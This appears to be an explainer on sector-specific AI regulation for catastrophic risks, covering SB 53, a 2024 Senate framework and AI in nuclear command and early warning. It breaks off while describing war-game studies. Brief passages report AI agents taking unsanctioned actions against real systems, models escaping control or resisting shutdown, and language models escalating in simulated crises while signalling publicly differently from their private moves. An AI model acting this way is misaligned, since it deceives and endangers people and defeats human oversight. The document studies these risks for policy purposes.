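# Sector-Specific AI Regulation for Catastrophic Risks: Nuclear Command, Military Uses and Other High-Hazard Fields

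## What does it mean to regulate AI sector by sector?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Regulating AI sector by sector means writing separate rules for the fields in which it might do harm, such as banking, medicine or weapons, instead of one law for AI in general. The idea has attracted people who worry about AI catastrophes, because in a few fields one failure could kill an enormous number of people: the command of nuclear weapons, weapons that pick their own targets, the engineering of pathogens, and infrastructure such as power grids.

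Writers use the terms "horizontal" and "sector-specific" loosely. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, distinguish them by subject matter. A horizontal law is about AI itself and applies to AI systems or models in any field. A sector rule governs one field, such as financial services, health or elections, and applies to AI only there. The classification does not depend on who issues the rule. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial free zone, has AI provisions in its data protection regulations, and Schwab and colleagues class those provisions as horizontal because their subject is not finance.

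Some authors say "vertical" where others say "sectoral", but the terms differ slightly. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) used "vertical" for separate regulations aimed at different applications or types of AI, giving China's rules on particular kinds of algorithm as the example. Under that definition, a rule for one kind of algorithm that applies in every field is vertical but not sectoral.

### Who bears the duty, what triggers it, and when

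People can follow a sector rule only if they know who bears the duty, what triggers it and when it applies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) makes nearly the same demand of all AI regulation, because an AI product has layers, often from different companies, and it can be unclear which company bears a duty. The core layer is the model, which consists of the numerical parameters that a developer has adjusted through training and the architecture that arranges them. The system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as an interface and safety filters.

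A sector rule places the duty on whoever already answers to the field's authority, such as a bank, a hospital or an air force. Using AI in that field triggers the duty, so the rule tends to apply from deployment onwards. Schwab and colleagues found this pattern in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, where every enforceable sector provision applies to a system already running inside a supervised organisation.

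A horizontal law has to specify who has duties under it because it cannot rely on an existing regime to identify them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 names several such parties. The European Commission's copy of *Article 3* defines a "provider" as one who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service, and a "deployer" as one who uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

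Horizontal laws also differ in what triggers them, and some are triggered by how AI is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking, insurance and education. Although the bill was triggered only by use, it was not a sector rule, because it covered all those fields at once.

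Model-based rules apply to an AI model because of a property of the model itself. They usually target general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into products in many sectors. The models behind popular chatbots are general-purpose, and the most capable general-purpose models at any time are called "frontier" models. To identify frontier models, legislators mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to file safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

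Compute is easy to count, but it is only a rough measure of danger, and the number of models above any fixed threshold grows over time. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the first model to pass 10^26 operations appeared in February 2025, and cites a projection that roughly 30 notable models will be above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

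Entity-based regulation imposes duties on a company because of the company's own characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach for frontier AI, offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. The duties could then extend to conduct not tied to a particular model, such as vetting staff or guarding trade secrets, and would apply whether or not the company was releasing anything.

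Statutes mix these types. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, starts from a model: it applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It then adds a test of the company, and keeps its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, also spreads the duties over time:

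- Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from their own internal use of their models.
- On or before the release of a new model, they must publish a report on it.
- After a critical safety incident they have 15 days to tell the state. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

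None of this requires developers to get permission to train a model. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments authorise developers to train potentially risky frontier systems only if those developers submit to oversight.

Timing matters especially for bans, which Schwab and colleagues sort into three types. A ban on a capability, something a system must not be able to do, implies testing before release. A ban on a use implies policing what people do, and a ban on an outcome implies incident reports and liability after the harm. In their sample, bans address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Waiting until someone misuses a system may be tolerable for fraud, but it is plainly too late for a pandemic.

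### Two meanings of "sector"

For years, the AI systems that regulators dealt with each did one job, such as scoring loan applications or sorting job candidates. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why sector rules suited such systems in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Developers knew the final use, often because they built the system with the customer. The harm a system could do fell within the sector where it was used, and that sector already had laws, such as those on credit, housing or employment.

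A general-purpose AI model deployed in one field can cause harm in another, so "sector" can now mean either the field of deployment or the field of harm. People who call for sector rules do not always notice which one they mean.

Suppose an air force installs AI in a missile-warning centre to sort signals from radars and satellites. The danger arises in the centre, and the defence ministry has authority over the centre. The ministry can order tests, forbid the system, or require an officer to check every alarm against a separate source.

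Suppose that a man at home asks a general chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus. Any harm would fall within the field of biology, but the chatbot company runs no laboratory and handles no pathogens, so a laboratory regulator has no authority over it. The man is not a "deployer" under the EU's definition either, if his use is private and non-professional. That leaves the model's developer and any business that sells the man the biological materials he needs. Only a law that covers AI developers as such can reach the developer, but biology's own rules can bind the seller without mentioning AI. A demand to "regulate AI in biology" could mean either kind of law, though the two would have almost nothing in common.

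Wang and colleagues describe the steps to a biological attack as a "risk chain". The attacker starts with an intention, forms an idea, and obtains data such as a pathogen's genome, then a live organism, which they must grow, test and release. A chatbot can help a great deal with reading and planning, but the later steps need materials and equipment, so an ordinary biosecurity rule can still stop someone at those steps even if a chatbot has already helped them.

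Schwab and colleagues write that a sectoral instrument "reaches only as far as its parent regime does." Their counts support this. Of the 97 sector provisions they found, only 25 place any requirement on AI providers, and just four call for evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, none of which is enforceable. The study excludes defence, so it doesn't show how far a military authority can push its suppliers.

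### What makes a risk catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or of damage to society on a comparable scale. There is no natural threshold between a disaster and a catastrophe, so each law sets its own. SB 53 covers risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Legislators first chose a different number of people. An early California State Assembly committee analysis gives the figure as 100, and a later one gives 50. The term covers a very wide range of harm, since a bad rail accident can kill 50 people and a nuclear war could kill tens of millions.

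SB 53 also counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a risk of nuclear war created by an American missile-warning centre could fall outside California's definition.

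The EU's nearest term is "systemic risk", which has no casualty figure. It means a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to things like public health and security. Maldonado notes that the EU's code of practice narrows this to four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

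Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons have traditionally required expertise, restricted materials and coordination between several disciplines. Wang and colleagues think that general-purpose models could make the necessary knowledge easier to get, but that any real attack would still depend on what the attacker can do in the physical world.

Whether a harm can be reversed matters as well as its size. A court can order a bank to compensate the people it wrongly refused, but nobody can recall a virus or undo a nuclear strike. Wang and colleagues treat this as a reason to act before the harm, since remedies afterwards may be worth little. They also acknowledge that catastrophes have little or no track record, so their probability is nearly impossible to estimate precisely, and rules made in advance will rest on thinner evidence than, for example, rules on road safety.

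"Long-term safety" covers both dangers from more capable future systems and uses of present AI whose results would be permanent. The future dangers include especially loss of control, in which people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down a system. But even simple software could give a nuclear commander a false alarm, with consequences that would last for generations.

Near-term and long-term risks are hard to separate. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Schuett (2019) doubts that the distinction is always useful, because many safety problems span both. Recent events support his view. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed nineteen cases in ten evaluation runs of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. These incidents were not a catastrophe, but they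 make it hard to treat loss of control as only a distant risk.

### Should a law define AI or the risk?

Schuett's main argument, in a paper first posted in 2019 and later revised, is that it makes little sense to start by defining AI if the aim is to prevent particular disasters. He derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. The definition must not include cases that need no regulation or exclude cases that do. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to remain usable as the technology changes.

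Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only one of these criteria, flexibility. Defining AI as the ability to achieve goals in the world would bring game-playing programs under the law. Another definition, doing what would require intelligence in a human, would make the law depend on what counts as intelligence, which is disputed.

Schuett argues that "AI" is much vaguer than most of the terms courts regularly interpret, and that leaving its meaning to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did define AI, but Schuett calls that definition an "empty shell" because the annexes, which listed techniques and high-risk applications, determined what the law would cover. That seems a fair reading of the proposal, and it supports his argument.

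He proposes that legislators name the risk they want to reduce and then define the law's scope by what causes it. The cause may be a technical approach (how developers make the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do). He judges that none of these is enough alone, though he admits his assessment is subjective. A definition based on the capability to move physical objects, for instance, would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. He therefore combines the three categories, as in a rule for police use of facial recognition systems that rely on a particular training method.

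Regulating AI by application works well for the missile-warning centre. A rule could cover any software that informs a decision to launch, whether it is a frontier model or a statistical program from the 1980s, and nobody would need to decide whether the old program counts as AI. The chatbot is harder to regulate this way because nobody built it to grow viruses, so a list of applications will not include it. The rule has to be based on what the model can help people do.

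Schuett sees the same difficulty with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Because such a system is meant to be general, he thinks listing its applications is less useful and suggests that legislators focus on capabilities instead, such as the ability to improve itself repeatedly.

Wang and colleagues have a stronger preference for regulating applications and consequences, but they allow an exception. They would accept technical triggers such as training compute where rules on use are impractical, where the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the costs. Catastrophic misuse of general-purpose models is one of their leading candidates for this exception. The advice to follow the risk therefore supports a sector rule when the danger comes from using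 AI in a particular setting, but it supports regulating the developer when the danger comes from what a model can do for any user.

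## Which sectors have been singled out, and why those?

People who propose rules against AI catastrophes keep returning to the same few fields, and each field has at least one concrete proposal behind it:

- Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. In the US Senate, Kirsten Gillibrand has sponsored a bill on AI in this field.
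- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign from September 2025, wants an international agreement on AI prohibitions by the end of 2026. Schwab and colleagues report that its workshops converged on six areas, one of which is lethal autonomous weapons.
- For biological and chemical weapons, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the case of a model that could guide a novice through building one. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises in advance to have certain safeguards in place if a model proves to have a certain dangerous ability.
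- Four US senators proposed in 2024 that developers of the largest models guard against their use in cyberattacks, along with three other threats.
- Critical infrastructure means systems such as power grids and water supplies. Participants at the Seventh Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI policy, judged that the world needs a red line against AI controlling such systems autonomously.

"Sector" means the field where someone uses the AI in the cases of nuclear command, autonomous weapons and infrastructure, but the field where the harm falls in the cases of weapon-making and cyberattack. The Global Call and the Athens Roundtable also list dangers that aren't specific to any field, such as loss of control and mass manipulation.

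### The 2024 senators' framework

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the largest AI models, limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Jack Reed), they explained the choice by citing experts in government, industry and universities who believed that advanced AI could one day help foreign adversaries, terrorists or less sophisticated attackers develop such weapons. The nuclear threat they meant was AI helping someone build a bomb, and they did not address AI inside America's own nuclear command, where the user would be the government.

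AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would have had to vet their customers and report large purchases. Developers would have had to notify an overseer before training, build in safeguards against threats in those four fields, and protect the model from theft.

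They would also have needed a licence before release. The licence evaluation could consider only whether the safeguards against the four threats were sufficient. A low-risk model might get a licence for open-source release, which lets anyone download it, and a riskier one might get a licence only for vetted customers.

This was a horizontal proposal, but the senators used a list of fields to decide which harms would count, and they wanted to borrow expertise from those fields. They left open whether the overseer would be an interagency body, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency. In each case, AI scientists would have worked with specialists in biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and nuclear security, whom existing agencies could lend.

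The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but objected to the short list of threats. It wanted the framework to also cover AI systems that people cannot control, since these could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning users. This gap matters because an overseer who may consider only four threats could not refuse a licence to a model merely because it resisted being shut down. The senators partly addressed this by having the overseer study new risks and report them to Congress.

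In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the framework, as the Office of Senator Angus King announced in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* added radiological risks to the list and would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The office would have estimated a "baseline risk", a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without a frontier model. Developers would then have tested how far their model raised the risk above that baseline. The bill would have barred the office from requiring tests for any other risk.

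A developer would no longer have needed a licence, but would instead have sent the office its test results before release. The office could have opened a review, with 90 days to finish it, and prohibited the release if it found the safeguards insufficient. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and the office could have fined companies up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

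Congress never voted on the bill. The American Institute of Physics's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists the bill's introduction as the only action, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) marks it as defunct. AGORA also misleadingly labels the April framework "enacted", though it was only a proposal. California's SB 53 did later cover the danger MIRI had raised, that a model could escape control.

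### Five tests for choosing a field

None of these proposals includes a formal method for choosing fields, but the reasons people give for them suggest five tests. Three concern the harm: how severe it could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how quickly it would happen. The other two concern whether a rule would work: whether some authority already has power over the field, and whether there is a chokepoint, a step that a harmful project must pass through and that few actors control, where a rule can be applied.

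The tests about harm have some support in ordinary risk analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) treats risk as a function of threat (who would act, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (including the scale and duration of the harm). It also warns that people may lose effective control of AI systems when time is short and information uncertain. Speed therefore matters a great deal in a military crisis, because an officer may have no time to check an AI system's output.

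The entries below are rough judgements. Finance is included for comparison.

| Field | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | Speed | Existing authority | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Tens of millions of deaths or more | No | Minutes | Strong: the state that owns the weapons | Strong: the command system itself |
| Autonomous weapons | Mass killing, or escalation to a larger war | No | Seconds to hours | Strong within each military, weak between states | Weak for small drones made from commercial parts |
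| Biological and chemical weapons | A pandemic; chemical attacks usually stay local | No | Months to prepare; days or weeks to spread | Partial: over laboratories and materials, not AI developers | Fairly strong: materials and equipment |
| Cyberattack and critical infrastructure | Long failures of power, water or hospitals | Often, though not the deaths | Seconds to days | Varies by industry and country | Weak for attackers; stronger for operators |
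| Finance | A severe economic crisis | Partly | Seconds to days | Strong: financial supervisors | Strong: licensed firms and exchanges |

Nuclear command is a strong candidate for regulation on every test. The harm would be extreme and quick, and the government that would have to obey the rule already controls the whole system. That makes a rule easy to design, though a government may still be unwilling to bind itself.

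Biology meets the tests of severity and irreversibility, but its existing authorities have no power over chatbot companies. Its own rules therefore have to control materials, for instance by requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Cyberattacks are even harder to control through sector rules, because an attacker may need little more than a computer and a capable model. Few companies can train such a model, so regulating its developer may be the best option available. The senators' hardware rules, which would have revealed who was buying enough computing power to train one, make sense for the same reason.

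Autonomous weapons and AI in infrastructure are less clearly catastrophic in themselves. One drone that picks the wrong target would kill far fewer people than a pandemic. The case for including these fields depends on scale and knock-on effects. The Federation of American Scientists argues that militaries using many AI tools could escalate a crisis in new ways, and that even a limited cyber incident can cascade through connected systems. Both seem plausible, but they involve more causal steps than a missile launch, so the evidence for each step matters more.

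### Why finance is regulated but rarely on the list

Finance easily meets the practical criteria because trading programs act in fractions of a second and supervisors already have power over every licensed bank. A financial crisis can ruin lives for years, but it causes few deaths directly, and governments can compensate depositors and rescue banks. People worried about mass death therefore tend to focus on other sectors.

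Financial services have more AI provisions than any other single sector in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. The five financial documents they found are guidance, reports or statements, not statutes. Even so, they class 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable, because the provisions come from bodies with enforcement powers. A bank that ignores such guidance can expect its supervisor to raise it at their next contact. Financial regulators don't need a catastrophe to justify a rule, and these documents deal with familiar concerns, such as money laundering in Israel, consumer protection in the United Arab Emirates and resilience to cyberattack in the United Kingdom.

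Financial and catastrophic risks overlap somewhat. The EU now applies the term "systemic risk" to the most advanced AI models, but it originally meant the risk that a financial system would fail and damage the wider economy. South Korea's 2026 guidelines ask financial companies to immediately report any AI incident that might grow into a systemic risk, but the guidelines are voluntary and companies face no penalty for failing to report.

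### What two mapping studies found in 2026

If governments chose fields by severity, their documents should concentrate on the most dangerous ones. Two studies from 2026 allow a partial check.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 684 US federal documents on AI, dated January 2020 to January 2026, with the opinions of 272 experts. A language model scored each document for how fully it covered 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 in a Delphi study, a survey in which people answer anonymously over several rounds.

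To compare the two, Hung and colleagues put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised vulnerability = (rating − 1) / 4

They then subtracted the share of documents on a given risk that also mention the sector. Experts gave finance the top rating for fraud, which becomes 1, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. Hung and colleagues squared each sector's 24 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. A second score replaces the share with the geometric mean of the share and a measure of how many of those documents cover the sector in depth.

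Finance and insurance had the largest gap on the first score, and finance and health care (which the study groups with social assistance) had the largest gaps on the second. Experts gave finance the top rating on 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the 684 documents mention it and 36 cover it in any detail. National security is mentioned in 415 documents and covered in detail in 282. National security and the information sector still had sizeable gaps when detail was counted, because experts rated both highly vulnerable.

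These scores can rank sectors, but they cannot measure how much protection is missing. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that a vulnerability rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity. Subtracting one from the other therefore has no natural meaning. Squaring the difference also removes the minus sign, so extra attention would raise a sector's score just as neglect does. The biggest problem is that the documents come from AGORA, which mostly leaves out general laws that don't mention AI, and banks and hospitals are subject to a great many of those. A law that makes a hospital liable for a wrong diagnosis, for example, protects patients whether or not it mentions software.

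The study also has no category for most of the fields on the catastrophe list. Nuclear command falls within the broader category of national security, and power grids share a category with shops and transport. The figures for kinds of risk are more useful. The category covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appears in 112 documents, while AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones appears in 38. (An appendix swaps the descriptions of the first category and of fraud, which appears in 160 documents, so the first figure may be 160, but either number is far above 38.) Like the senators, federal documents thus emphasize misuse over loss of control.

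Schwab and colleagues studied "AI middle powers", economies that matter to how people use AI but host no frontier developer. Five researchers searched primary legal texts up to 30 July 2026 for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting and monitoring certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant instruments, counting laws, guidance, strategies and bills. Of these, 25 each govern a single sector. These 25 come from only ten jurisdictions and contain 97 of the 382 provisions found.

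| Sector | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Financial services | 21 |
| Digital services | 17 |
| Criminal law | 12 |
| Democracy and elections | 11 |
| Courts | 10 |
| Children's safety | 9 |
| Health | 8 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 |
| Market competition | 4 |

Only cybersecurity is plainly on the catastrophe list as well. Nuclear command and autonomous weapons could not have appeared because the study excludes defence, but that does not explain the absence of biology or civilian infrastructure. Of the study's 127 sectoral and horizontal prohibitions, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability or autonomous control of infrastructure. Schwab and colleagues observe that prohibitions are most common where they could be built on existing law, such as criminal law or online safety law. In this sample, then, existing legal authority predicts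 AI rules better than the severity of the risk does. The researchers did not choose the twenty jurisdictions at random, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

Counts like these show what officials have written about but much less about who is safe, and neither study checked whether anyone complied. Hung and colleagues give a narrow document the same weight as a major executive order, and they include proposals, so a framework that never bound anyone can count as much as a law. Schwab and colleagues make one record for each section of a document, so a long set of guidelines can outweigh a short statute.

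People may also obey guidance that isn't legally binding. Schwab and colleagues found no binding AI law in Japan, but a Japanese expert told them that people who receive a ministry's guidance understand it to mean "obey". Neither study would count a classified rule, even though an enforced order that kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions could prevent more deaths than a hundred strategy papers.

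## How could AI in nuclear command lead to nuclear war?

AI could contribute to a nuclear war by changing what leaders believe in the minutes before they decide whether to launch. It could do this without the authority to launch weapons itself, which almost nobody wants to give it. The American system shows where this could happen.

### From sensor to launch

1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars later pick up the missile itself. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, this stage is already partly automated. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile.
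2. Officers assess whether the warning is real, mainly by comparing different sensors. AI could help them match a heat signal against known launches or notice that a sensor has broken. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence.
3. If the warning looks serious, senior commanders hold a conference with the president and describe the possible responses. Decision support, meaning AI that sorts information or proposes options while a person formally decides, could enter here.
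4. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. American policy keeps this decision with a human.
5. The military sends a coded order to the missile, submarine or bomber crews. AI may help protect these communications from hackers.
6. The crews check the codes and launch. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less. After detection and assessment, the president might have ten minutes or less to order a launch before the first warheads arrived. He could also wait, since American submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate later.

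Militaries keep secret how much AI they have added to these steps. Researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as cybersecurity. Chris McGuire, a former US official, expects much wider use. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he calls it "profoundly wrong" to demand that NC3 contain no AI, because AI will greatly help warning and detection. He would forbid AI only in the decision to use the weapons.

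That distinction is sensible, but the danger remains because a president who makes the final decision still depends on information from the first three steps.

### False warnings

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland detected the moon rising over Norway and signalled a Soviet missile attack, reportedly with 99.9% certainty. Officers at the North American Air Defense Command doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

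On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. The system had shown only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that a report from Petrov could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate immediately. However, his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

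In both cases, people used knowledge that did not come from the sensors. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether the launch is a threat.

A simple calculation shows why that context matters so much. Suppose that a real attack has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, that the warning system detects 99.9% of real attacks, and that it also gives a false alarm once every ten years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is then:

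real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms) = 0.000999 / (0.000999 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

The 99.9% is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, which is easy to mistake for the chance that an alarm is real. Because attacks are so rare, even a few false alarms will greatly outnumber the true ones.

Now suppose that AI makes false alarms ten times rarer:

0.000999 / (0.000999 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

This is a large improvement, but ten out of eleven alarms are still false. Raising the detection rate from 99.9% to 100% would barely change either result. Reducing false alarms would therefore do much more to prevent an accidental war than slightly improving detection.

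The example is a strong argument against letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on warnings alone, because no government should accept the rate of mistaken wars with either set of sensors. With the original sensors, the machine would start about 100 wars by mistake for every real attack it answered, and the first mistake would come after ten years on average. With the better sensors, it would start about ten by mistake for every real attack, and the first would come after a century on average.

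A second kind of sensor can greatly reduce false alarms if it fails for different reasons than the first. If radar wrongly confirmed only one in a hundred of the original system's false alarms, a confirmed false alarm would come once in a thousand years, and about half of all confirmed alarms would be real. AI that merges the two sets of data could lose some of this benefit, because a single software flaw might cause the AI to misread both.

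Officers in this example would still have reason to take some alarms seriously. If the chance of an attack were 1% in the worst week of a crisis, an alarm from the original system that week would be real about 84% of the time. But a president who launched on that alarm would still run about a one-in-six risk of starting a nuclear war with a country that had not attacked.

Governments might also use computers to estimate the chance of an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program meant to assess the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Modern AI can process far more data, but there is still no record of nuclear attacks from which to learn the signs that one is coming.

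### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms, acting on a wrong alert and failing to act on a real danger because no alert came. Keeping a human in the decision will achieve little if that officer trusts the computer more than Petrov did.

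People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Officers therefore need to know when to be suspicious of computers, not just be told to be suspicious.

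*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested who relies on AI advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants did ten real ones. In each, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft and had to say whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

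Participants with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got every round right.

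These differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't always a sign of bias, because the advice was sometimes correct. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

Kahn and colleagues addressed one of these limits by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. This suggests that training may help, though the researchers say they cannot prove it was the cause. The cadets had also volunteered for the study, and they were not under the pressure of assessing a missile attack that might kill them within half an hour.

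Better technology may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. In the warning example above, suppose that false alarms occur once every ten years and officers believe one in a hundred of them. If false alarms become ten times rarer but officers come to believe one in five, they will be fooled twice as often.

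### Less time to decide

AI could leave leaders with less time to think in a crisis. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that AI could speed up military operations so much that leaders feel forced to authorise a response before they understand the situation. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball adds that commanders under pressure might receive an algorithm-written menu of options that leaves out the more creative ways to end the crisis.

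Both are general arguments without data, but AI has accelerated conventional war. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, an American system called Maven gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. It helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

The same speed could help a president. If software took one minute over an analysis that used to take four, the president would have three more minutes to consult advisers or wait for a second sensor. But AI gives leaders more time to decide only if they don't use the minutes it saves to act sooner. In Iran, the United States used them to strike faster. By contrast, nobody gains from responding quickly to a false nuclear alarm, but leaders who fear losing their weapons may not feel free to wait.

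### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

A state deters a nuclear attack largely by being able to hit back, which strategists call a second strike. It therefore hides some of its weapons, especially in submarines. AI might help an enemy find them by searching huge amounts of sensor data. Garcia also expects AI to create new openings for cyberattacks on command systems, and Kimball warns that autonomous weapons might attack sites connected with nuclear forces during a conventional war.

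These uses of AI can be dangerous even if they don't work. A government that believes its weapons are vulnerable has a reason to keep them on higher alert, let lower-ranking officers launch them, or fire as soon as a warning arrives. Each of these makes a false alarm more likely to lead to war.

War games suggest that a chance to disable an enemy's nuclear command can tempt people to strike first. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in games Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. The games dealt with hacking rather than AI.

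The evidence that AI can find submarines is weaker. ChinaTalk discusses transparent oceans as a possible future capability. For now, this mechanism depends mostly on governments' fear that AI could find their submarines.

### What language models did in simulated crises

An AI that advises leaders during a nuclear crisis could raise the risk of war by recommending escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several large language models, the kind of AI behind popular chatbots, tended to escalate in simplified conflicts.

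In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at once. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

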